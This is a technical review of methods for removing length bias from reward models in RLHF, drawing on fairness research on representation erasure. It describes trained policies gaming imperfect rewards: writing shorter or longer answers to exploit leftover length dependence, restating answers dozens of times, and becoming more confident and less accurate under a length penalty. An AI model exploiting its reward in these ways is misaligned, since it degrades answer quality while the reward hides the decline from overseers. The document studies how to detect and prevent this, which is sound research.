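Marginal independence nearly closed the parity gap on every dataset, but it lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular data and widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. On Adult, it also made the scores almost useless for women. The slope relating women's scores to their actual incomes, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, fell from 0.96 to 0.06. The equalized-odds gap narrowed on COMPAS and the X-rays. The X-ray models lost little accuracy, possibly because they had removed the attribute only partly.

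Two details weaken the comparison. First, the equalized-odds result on Adult depends on the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of one chosen on validation data, marginal independence reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then predicted a high income for very few people. Second, the study's figures for class-conditional independence are inconsistent. Its list of individual runs shows equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult and 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch census, both worse than with ordinary training. The apparent success of class-conditional independence depends on these figures, though the case against marginal independence does not.

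A smaller experiment on the Dutch census is closer to the case of a reward model, where the policy sees only the score. Making only the score independent of sex gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 when the whole representation was made independent. Equalizing only the average scores of men and women within each outcome class left the equalized-odds gap between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.055 before, because the score distributions still differed in shape.

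### Which methods removed the attribute

The researchers also compared methods in 51 configurations on the edema task, with one training run each. The table gives the range over configurations for some of the methods. The last column shows how well the strongest probe could recover the patient's sex from the representation.

| Method | AUC for edema | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
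| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 |
| Gaussian moment matching | 0.832–0.839 | 0.650–0.853 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| HSIC penalty | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

LEACE did nothing to stop nonlinear probes, and sex was still easy to recover after LEOPARD, the projection method based on density matching. It was also easy to recover after ordinary adversarial training, which the researchers tested separately with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds. The average AUC for predicting sex after that training was still about 0.95.

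Normalizing flows removed most of the attribute on the tabular data, where the best probes reached AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 under marginal independence. On the X-rays, they greatly reduced leakage but never met the study's strict criterion for near-chance prediction. Methods that met it in some configurations, such as MMD and HSIC penalties, predicted edema less well. The researchers caution that these exploratory results do not show general limits of the methods.

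### When outcome rates change

The study proves that when a model is trained on one population and used on another with different group base rates, class-conditional independence still holds but marginal independence generally does not. The proof assumes that the model stays fixed and that only P(Y | A) changes, while the distribution of inputs within each combination of outcome and group stays the same.

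Under this assumption P(h | Y, A) cannot change, so if the groups have the same distribution of h within each class, they still do after the base rates change. But each group's overall distribution of h mixes its two classes in proportions π_a and 1 − π_a, and those proportions have changed. For example, if h equals Y and both groups have a base rate of 0.5, h is independent of group both overall and within each class. If one group's base rate then falls to 0.2, its average h also falls to 0.2 while the other group's stays at 0.5, but h is still the same for everyone within each class.

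To test this, the researchers trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. The parity gap under marginal independence rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap under class-conditional independence fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

Training the policy violates the assumption because it makes high-reward responses more common within each class. This alone does no harm, since the earlier proof that optimization preserves full independence also applies within each class. If the reward is independent of length among a prompt's correct responses and among its incorrect ones, optimization doesn't change the share of long responses in either class, and the reward stays independent of length in both.

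The risk comes from changes that do not act through this reward alone. For example, a second reward might make long answers correct more often. If the long correct answers are the same kind as before, the study's result applies, and only class-conditional independence is guaranteed to hold. If the policy instead learns to pad its answers with text of a kind the reference policy almost never produced, neither guarantee covers the new responses.

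### Leakage within classes after global erasure

A representation can pass a test for linear guardedness and still reveal the attribute among cases with the same outcome. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. The law of total covariance gives

cov(h, A) = E[cov(h, A | Y)] + cov(E[h | Y], E[A | Y]).

LEACE makes the left side zero. If the outcome classes still have different average representations, and A is more common in one class than in the other, the second term on the right is not zero. The first term must then cancel it, so h covaries with A within at least one class.

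Applying the identity to a reward shows how decorrelation overcorrects. Suppose short and long answers are equally common, and 60 percent of long answers and 40 percent of short ones are correct. A perfect reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so long answers average 0.2 more than short ones. Subtracting 0.2 from every long answer's reward brings the correlation to zero, but a correct long answer then scores 0.8 while a correct short one scores 1. At t = 10, the share of long answers falls from 50 to 17 percent, although most correct answers from the reference policy are long.

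He and colleagues measured this leakage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. They applied LEACE to embeddings from an image model trained on chest X-rays.

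| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, AUC for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network, AUC for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker without the diagnosis, AUC for tube | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker within diagnosis classes, AUC for tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict from the LEACE embeddings who had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. A routine audit would have passed these embeddings because a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the attacker's score across all diagnoses, 0.804, was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

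LEACE also damaged the linear classifier in the way the identity predicts. Before erasure, the classifier detected treated pneumothorax more easily than untreated pneumothorax. Afterward it detected treated pneumothorax less easily, because equalizing the average scores of patients with and without a tube meant lowering the scores of those with one.

He and colleagues' method, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the covariance with the attribute within each class. For linear classifiers, it recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with about the same leakage within classes. But it removes only linear traces, and the attacker in the table could use a neural network. On 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs, the gain appeared mainly where task and attribute were strongly associated, and the planned test over all pairs was not statistically significant.

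Another method in the comparison, which subtracts the average difference between the groups from each embedding, increased leakage within classes. A neural attacker's AUC was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than on the original embeddings. The method resembles the common correction that subtracts the average effect of length from a reward.

### Length that carries information about quality

Full independence has different downsides for a policy than for a classifier. For the same question, 60 percent of long answers and 40 percent of short ones are correct. Optimizing the perfect reward at t = 2 raises accuracy from 50 to 88 percent and the share of long answers from 50 to 58 percent. Class-conditional independence allows this shift because the reward depends only on correctness.

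Marginal independence keeps the share of long answers at 50 percent, and there are several ways to achieve it:

| Reward | Accuracy at t = 2 | Limit under strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, depends on length | 88% | 100% |
| Gives no point to a third of correct long answers | 86% | 100% |
| Gives no point to a sixth of correct long answers and one point to a sixth of incorrect short ones | 80% | 90% |

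Both independent rewards have error rates that add up to 0.2, the minimum the bound allows. But withholding a deserved point only slows the policy's improvement, while awarding an undeserved one teaches it to give wrong answers. The loss is much larger when only long answers can be correct, as with a proof. Marginal independence then keeps half the responses short, so at least half are wrong no matter how strong the optimization is.

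The main argument for full independence is that developers often lack a trustworthy Y. Zheng and colleagues point out that the training labels favor wordy answers and that unbiased labels are practically impossible to get. Wang and colleagues' conditional penalty uses the annotators' preference as Y, so it preserves their bias. *RRM* (2024) treats length as an artifact and trains the reward to capture only what is left without it. If length has no bearing on quality, this sacrifices no accuracy, because the base rates are equal and the error bound is zero.

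Length is often related to quality, which is the argument for the class-conditional target. According to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the right condition depends on how the data were generated, and enforcing the wrong one can discard more information than necessary. When a program can check correctness, as in mathematics, Y is available, and class-conditional independence is the better target for length.

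Class-conditional independence can also overcorrect if Y is coarse. The fairness study gives the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. Matching predictions across groups among all patients with the disease hides this real difference. Similarly, the longer of two correct answers may be more thorough, but if Y records only correctness, there is no basis in Y for giving the longer answer a higher reward. Class-conditional independence also does not prove that a reward ignores length. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) finds that such conditions give little assurance that a prediction would stay the same if only the attribute changed.

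One compromise is to reduce the dependence rather than eliminate it. In the fairness study's edema task, marginal alignment lowered the equalized-odds gap from 0.102 to 0.019 at about half strength, but only to 0.048 at nearly full strength. The weaker setting is clearly better for a classifier, but it is riskier for a reward because a strongly optimized policy can exploit the remaining dependence.

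## What happens when a policy is trained against a debiased reward?

A policy trained against a debiased reward can exploit the remaining dependence, or it can shift to an attribute that the correction didn't cover. Two 2026 studies show these outcomes. In one, researchers subtracted a length trend from a reward for mathematics answers, and responses became shorter or longer depending on how much of the trend they subtracted. In the other, a length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate.

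### A frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* takes its reward from a critic, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict the final reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and its critic for 800 steps on about 560,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and used its score at the last token of each response as the reward, so further training needed no marked answers.

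The critic's score falls steeply with length, and much of that decline is justified because longer responses are less often correct. Across 16,384 responses, the average score fell from 0.88 in the shortest tenth to 0.13 among responses that hit the length limit, while accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But the average score also fell with length among responses with the same outcome, from 0.92 to 0.61 for correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 for incorrect ones. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. A policy can exploit this bias by writing less, as in the raw-score run mentioned earlier, where responses became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps.

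The correction is a table of offsets, one for each tenth of the length distribution. Each offset is the average of two differences: the mean score of correct responses in that tenth minus the mean for all correct responses, and the same difference for incorrect responses. Subtracting the offset from a response's score removes the typical length trend among responses with the same outcome and keeps the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

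However, one table of offsets cannot fit both correct and incorrect responses. The score falls by about 0.31 from short to long correct responses but by only 0.20 for incorrect ones. Subtracting a trend halfway between them removes too little from correct responses and too much from incorrect ones. After the correction, the correlation between score and length rose from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct responses and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Averaging over the two groups would hide most of the remaining correlation because the signs are opposite.

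### Four strengths of correction

To see what a policy does with such leftovers, the researchers trained four policies on the continuous score, subtracting a different share of a length curve for each. They fitted this curve to 12,046 finished responses. One policy had no correction and one had the full curve subtracted. For the other two, the correction followed the curve up to 2,828 tokens for one and 3,558 for the other, then stayed constant.

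In the study, debiasing strength is the spread of the subtracted term among eight responses to a problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The table reports accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy scored 21.2 percent, and a policy trained on true labels peaked at 25.0 percent.

| Debiasing strength | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Responses cut off at the limit |
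|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 5% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 23% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 26% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 97% |

The reward still favored brevity under weak correction but came to favor length under strong correction. Interpolating between the middle rows suggests that a correction strength of about 20 percent would have kept length constant. That value may work only for a given amount of training, because the penalty needed to keep an attribute's frequency fixed generally depends on how strongly the policy is optimized.

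The policy trained on the fully corrected score reached the highest accuracy of any run in the study, then finished with the lowest of the four. As its accuracy fell, it restated its answer more often, from 1.8 times per response at the start to 68 times at step 250, when 91 percent of responses never finished their reasoning. The usual warning signs were missing. The average score stayed within 0.075 of true accuracy on the training problems, and the randomness of the policy's output barely changed.

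Another variant compared each response's reward with the average for the same problem. It peaked at 28.3 percent and ended at 15.8 percent. Subtracting that average cannot remove the length correction, because the correction differs between responses to the same problem.

### Turning the score into pass or fail

The version that worked gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold at 0.5215 so that the share of passes among 512 sample responses matched the share of correct answers. The pass-or-fail reward agreed with the true outcome for 93.4 percent of these responses. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average response length stayed within 13 percent of its starting value, even though the offsets had a debiasing strength of 91 percent.

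The threshold limits how much the policy can gain from length, because a response that already passes earns nothing more from a higher score. The formula for an attribute's new frequency makes this precise. If a share p(a) of responses with attribute value a pass, and a share p of all responses pass, then

Q(a) = P(a)·(1 + p(a)·(e^t − 1)) / (1 + p·(e^t − 1)).

As t grows, group a's share approaches P(a)·p(a)/p instead of going to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, rewards for short and long responses both average zero but have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The continuous reward raises the share of long responses to 0.998 at t = 2. With a threshold at 0, half of each group passes, so the share stays at 0.50 at every t. With a threshold at 2, 16 percent of long responses pass but only 2 percent of short ones, so the share rises toward 0.87 as t grows.

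A pass-or-fail reward also makes zero correlation sufficient when the attribute has only two values, because zero covariance within each prompt then implies full independence. Developers could therefore equalize the two groups' pass rates after applying the threshold. The frozen-critic study instead corrected the score before applying the threshold, and length has many values.

The threshold did not work without the offsets. With a threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, responses became 20 percent shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Short responses still passed more often than equally correct long ones.

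### What pass or fail gives up

The three pass-or-fail runs peaked at an average of 25.7 percent on AIME 2026, compared with 29.2 percent for the best continuous run. Their average over the last ten evaluations was 22.1 percent, close to the 22.5 percent of the policy trained on true labels. On four benchmarks together, one of the three runs reached 41.1 percent, while the policy trained on true labels reached 41.8 percent and the starting policy scored 40.0 percent. So the pass-or-fail reward roughly matched true labels, but neither improved the policy much.

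The pass-or-fail reward also became less accurate as the policy changed. Its pass rate was at most one point above the true success rate at the start but 4.5 to 5.4 points above it by step 300. The critic still ranked responses about as well as before, so the problem was probably the threshold, which let more wrong answers through.

A binary reward also discards differences that may matter. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs, rewarding them either for the exact overlap with the correct box or for passing an overlap threshold. All the models did about equally well at the loosest standard, but those trained with binary rewards fell behind at standards stricter than their threshold. Sampling more attempts did not help, because a barely acceptable box earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one. *What Broke & Why* (2026)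 notes another drawback, which is that methods that compare responses within a group get no training signal when every response to a prompt passes or every one fails.

### What the frozen-critic study leaves open

The study does not show that nonlinear dependence caused the drift, because linear correlations of −0.26 and +0.22 also remained within the outcomes. A cleaner experiment would remove every correlation within each problem and outcome, then vary only the spread or the tails of the reward.

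Length and accuracy also moved together across the four policies, so the results cannot show whether longer reasoning produced the high peak or whether the growth in length caused the later decline. The continuous and pass-or-fail runs differed in their offsets and debiasing strengths as well as in the threshold.

Each continuous policy was trained only once, and the highest of many evaluations on 30 problems is partly luck. A statistical correction for this luck lowers the best continuous run's peak to 25.7 percent, still above the binary runs' corrected peaks of 21.4 to 22.7 percent. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the results show what happens when nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

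### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues studied a different risk, which they call reward bias substitution: a correction reduces the reward's reliance on one attribute, and optimization then pushes harder on another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. The reward was

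score − λ·(number of tokens)/100,

where the score came from a public Skywork reward model. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps each and a KL penalty of β = 0.02. The table shows averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194–212] | 188 [181–195] | 170 [161–179] |
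| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78–0.82] | 0.82 [0.80–0.83] | 0.84 [0.82–0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53–0.58] | 0.52 [0.47–0.57] | 0.41 [0.29–0.52] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59–0.62] | 0.61 [0.59–0.63] | 0.62 [0.60–0.63] |

TriviaQA asks factual questions with free-form answers, and the model also states how likely its answer is to be right. The strongest penalty made the policy more confident while its accuracy fell by 15 points. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge. The policy also did not become significantly more likely to change its answer when a user objected.

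The penalty is the likely cause, because the runs without it stayed close to the original model. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers. They did not test directly whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. The rise in confidence was also small, and the loss of accuracy varied widely between runs.

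### Why independence from length would not prevent this

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Suppose half of all responses hedge and half sound confident, and 80 percent of the hedged responses are long, compared with 20 percent of the confident ones. The reward gives one point for length and one for confidence. At t = 1, the share of confident responses rises from 0.50 to 0.61. If a developer removes the point for length, the share rises to 0.73 instead, and deducting a point for length raises it to 0.83. The reward for confidence is the same in all three cases, but the point for length partly offset it because hedged responses are more often long.

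Lamparth and colleagues penalized length at a fixed rate, which did not make the reward independent of length. Full independence would keep optimization from changing length, but other traits, such as confidence, could still change. If confident and hedged responses are equally long, a reward of one point for confidence is independent of length. Optimizing against it leaves length unchanged but, at t = 2, raises the share of confident responses from 0.50 to 0.88.

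Developers could add confidence to the list of attributes to remove, but the list may be long. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit that tested 17 attributes on the same Skywork model and found 10 that the reward model favored and a stronger language model disfavored, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a similar length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had measured how confident a trained policy's responses were.

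### No direct comparison of the four methods

No published experiment appears to have compared policies optimized equally strongly against rewards debiased in four ways: decorrelation, linear erasure, adversarial debiasing and an independence penalty. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison.

Li and colleagues tested DIR, their mutual information penalty, in a PPO experiment that also included ALBM, an earlier method that penalizes Pearson correlation. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy trained with ALBM averaged 63.9 percent accuracy across benchmarks and 722 tokens per response, compared with 66.2 percent and 679 tokens for DIR. The experiment did not include an erasure or adversarial method, and it did not vary optimization strength. Yang and colleagues did train policies with an adversarial method, but their adversary never predicts length, so their results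 do not supply the missing comparison.

Lamparth and colleagues compared linear erasure, which removes a length direction, with a curve-based length correction, using best-of-n selection and the same five reward models. On AlpacaEval, erasure improved the quality of the selected responses for four models, while the curve-based correction improved it for two and worsened it for two. Because best-of-n selection does not change the policy, these results cannot show what happens when a policy learns to produce new kinds of response.

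*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a policy on a reward signal after projecting out unwanted directions, much as linear erasure does. Average output length climbed to the limit of 2,048 tokens with an uncorrected reward, but not with the corrected one. The experiment did not compare this projection with other debiasing methods.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure of a decorrelated reward. It compares ODIN, which decorrelates the reward from length, with several transformations of an ordinary reward, using Gemma2-2B trained with PPO for one pass over the data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

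| Reward used for training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Clipped near the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR (sigmoid) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN did not prevent the collapse, and its policy wrote the longest responses of all. Decorrelating a reward from length therefore doesn't ensure that a policy trained on it will write short responses. The ODIN paper had reported good policies, so this result probably depends on the training setup. The policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed too, and the experiment doesn't show whether leftover dependence on length caused ODIN's failure.

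### Bounding the reward

PAR, the most successful method in the table, changes the reward used in training but not the reward model. It replaces a response's score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. Training at optimization strength t can therefore multiply the probability of one response relative to another by at most e^t.

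Bounding the reward limits the effect of extreme scores but does not remove dependence. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, applying the sigmoid with r_ref = 0 lowers the share of long responses at t = 2 from 0.998 to 0.53. Part of this reduction comes from weaker optimization, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. At t = 10, the share rises to 0.76. Similarly, the policy that Fu and colleagues trained with PAR wrote responses 34 percent longer than the starting model's.

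The kind of bound matters. The clipped reward's limits in the table moved with the running average, so they could rise along with the scores. Fu and colleagues also found that PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so some of PAR's benefit under PPO seems to come from stabilizing the critic's training.

### Grouping similar scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several reward levels instead of one threshold. It runs the reward model several times with small random changes to estimate how uncertain each score is, then gives the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to tell apart.

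Their theory assumes that true quality comes in distinct levels and that each score equals its level plus an error smaller than half the gap between levels. Thresholds midway between the levels then recover quality exactly. Among responses of equal quality, the thresholded reward is independent of every attribute, including those nobody has thought to test. The frozen critic does not meet this condition, because its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap.

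Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method by planting a bias towards hedging words such as "possibly". In one setting, 80 percent of the reward model's training pairs rewarded following instructions and 20 percent rewarded hedging. A policy trained on the raw reward hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and preserved performance. Clipping extreme scores worked well when only 10 percent of pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

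They also trained policies on four public reward models. Grouping clearly helped in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. However, one run that used grouping with a Skywork model failed, which lowered its average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 51.6 to 33.4 percent. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained models for empathetic conversation, reward hacking began later with discrete rewards than with continuous ones.

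### Stronger KL penalties and early stopping

A stronger KL penalty reduces t, so the policy is less able to exploit any remaining dependence. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1, the policy earned less reward but won more comparisons. In Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 improved MATH accuracy with all four unmodified reward models, in one case from 39.5 to 48.5 percent. But a stronger penalty also limits useful learning and does not correct the reward. The GRPO policies that became overconfident were trained with a KL penalty throughout.

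Early stopping limits optimization by ending training before the policy gets worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how the policy changes with optimization strength, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, the best stopping point is the peak, which the paper calls the hacking threshold.

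Finding that point requires a measure of true quality, because the reward can keep rising after quality starts to fall. In the frozen-critic study, held-out accuracy showed the decline, but the average score did not. The number of times a response restated its answer had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy, compared with −0.51 for length. The researchers suggest basing a stopping rule on this count but did not test one. With PAR, Fu and colleagues found that the win rate was still high when the reward leveled off, so the plateau can serve as a stopping signal in their setting.

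### Refitting on the policy's new responses

A correction fitted to the original policy's responses can become outdated as training changes them. In the frozen-critic study, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64 during otherwise stable runs. The researchers refitted both the offsets and the threshold when they lowered the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens. The refitted offsets still left a 0.049 gap between the scores of short and long responses with the same outcome, so the researchers multiplied the offsets by 1.7 to remove it. In the resulting run, the pass rate exceeded true accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, although half the responses were unfinished. They refitted once, before training, so this run does not test repeated refitting.

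Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the whole reward model repeatedly. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained a policy again. A larger reward model stood in for human annotators, so they could measure true reward directly. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most versions the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

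Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. One reason may be that, as in the unequal-spread example, a correction fitted only to an optimized policy's responses can be far too large when training restarts from the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from the original model in each round was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

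New labels can also limit the drift without refitting. In the frozen-critic experiment, when a random half of responses received their true label as the reward, the pass rate ended 1.3 points above true accuracy, instead of 4.5 to 5.4 points. This works when a program can check the answers, but labeling that many open-ended responses would be much more expensive.

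## How can one test whether exploitable dependence remains?

Tests on a fixed set of responses can reveal leftover dependence but cannot rule it out, so developers also need to optimize against the debiased reward and examine the resulting responses. In a re-test of two length corrections, for example, one nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length on the audit data, but in seven of ten cases it strengthened that correlation among responses to the same prompt.

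### Two length corrections under best-of-64

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats a reward as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length to all scored responses, pooled across prompts, and subtracts it from the rewards. It uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives more weight to responses of similar length. It requires no training and calibrates 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

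The calibration method assumes that average true quality is the same at every response length. It raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response to a prompt. So a curve fitted to data pooled across prompts can improve choices between responses to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues compared this calibration with probe removal, which deletes a length direction from the reward model's last hidden vector. The same experiment appears in *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the one it scored highest. The researchers fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with 512 test prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

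Each cell below lists three values, in order: no correction, probe removal and calibration. The correlations are averages over prompts.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy of selected answers, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.005 / 0.048 | 0.297 / −0.005 / 0.015 | 32.8% / 36.4% / 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.011 / −0.099 | 0.030 / 0.001 / 0.146 | 71.5% / 71.3% / 67.9% |
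| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / 0.087 / −0.065 | 0.022 / −0.007 / 0.112 | 68.3% / 68.5% / 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / 0.032 / −0.138 | −0.005 / −0.008 / 0.134 | 71.9% / 71.9% / 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / 0.041 / −0.228 | −0.024 / −0.013 / 0.074 | 65.8% / 65.7% / 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but raised the within-prompt average from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, the within-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096. Probe removal lowered the within-prompt averages to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K. It moved the correlation toward zero in every case except one, where the change was negligible.

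The likely reason is that the pooled trend mixes two different trends. Suppose that each extra word adds w to the reward among responses to the same prompt. Let v be the slope of average reward against average length across prompts, and let s be the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts. By the law of total covariance, the pooled slope is

(1 − s)·w + s·v.

Subtracting a line with the pooled slope leaves a within-prompt slope of s·(w − v). For example, suppose w is 1 point per 100 words, v is 2 and s is one half. The pooled slope is then 1.5, and the corrected reward falls by 0.5 points per 100 words within each prompt.

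The signs in the table fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long responses may tend to get high scores, which would make v larger than w and cause the correction to penalize length. On GSM8K, harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, which would make v negative. Subtracting a negative slope rewards length within each problem.

Probe removal avoids this mixture because its direction comes from comparing responses to the same prompt. For AlpacaEval, the researchers compared the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest, so differences between prompts largely canceled out.

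The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B after calibration, which also raised its within-prompt correlation on GSM8K from 0.030 to 0.146. But a correlation near zero did not guarantee better selections. On AlpacaEval, probe removal brought the same model's correlation close to zero, yet the responses it then selected won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with those it had selected before. The removed direction may have carried useful information as well as length.

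The re-test does not establish how well calibration works in general, because it used the default correction strength for every model, and Huang and colleagues' method lets users adjust that strength. The effects on AlpacaEval win rates were also small, from 1.8 points below parity to 1.2 points above it.

### Why audit data cannot certify a correction

A better statistic would have exposed the within-prompt trends, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the audit data is enough in general. Even with the reward, the correction and the audit data fixed, the outcome can depend on the reference policy. The correction succeeds with one reference policy, optimization shifts to a different unwanted attribute with another, and true quality falls with a third. Every score computed from the audit data, including ranking accuracy and win rate, is the same in all three cases,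 even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response.

In the proof, each response has three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit data, the three numbers are independent standard normal variables. In the reference policies, they are also standard normal, but length can correlate with confidence (ρ₁₂) and with quality (ρ₁₃).

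For a linear reward with coefficients c, optimization at strength t moves the averages from zero to t·Σc, where Σ is the reference policy's covariance matrix. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −t·ρ₁₂ and average quality by −t·ρ₁₃. Four reference policies give four outcomes:

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
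| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5t | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5t | +0.5t | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5t | −0.1t | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5t | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's long responses tend to be better, so rewarding length had improved quality by accident. In the third row, confidence falls, which still counts as substitution because the definition covers any change in another unwanted attribute. With ρ₁₂ = −0.5, confidence would rise instead, as it did in the training run with a length penalty.

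The theorem shows that such cases exist, but audits can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues tested ten reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the quality of the resulting policy fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

There is also an exception when the audited responses come from the reference policy, because a developer can then weight each response by exp(t·r) to estimate what the optimized policy would produce. This works only for moderate optimization. Suppose the audit includes 5,000 long responses in the unequal-spread example, where rewards average zero for both short and long responses but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. The standard error of the long responses' estimated average weight is about 10 percent of the average at t = 1 and about 42 times the average at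 t = 2.

### What the optimized policies add

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a converse. One can train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, and measure how average true quality and the average of each other unwanted attribute differ between them. These differences are enough to tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined only in terms of these differences.

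The result covers only averages. In the three-point example, optimization made medium-length responses much rarer without changing average length, so this comparison would not detect the shift. Lamparth and colleagues consider this limitation modest in practice because the biases developers usually target shift averages. The result also covers only measured attributes and requires a trustworthy measure of true quality.

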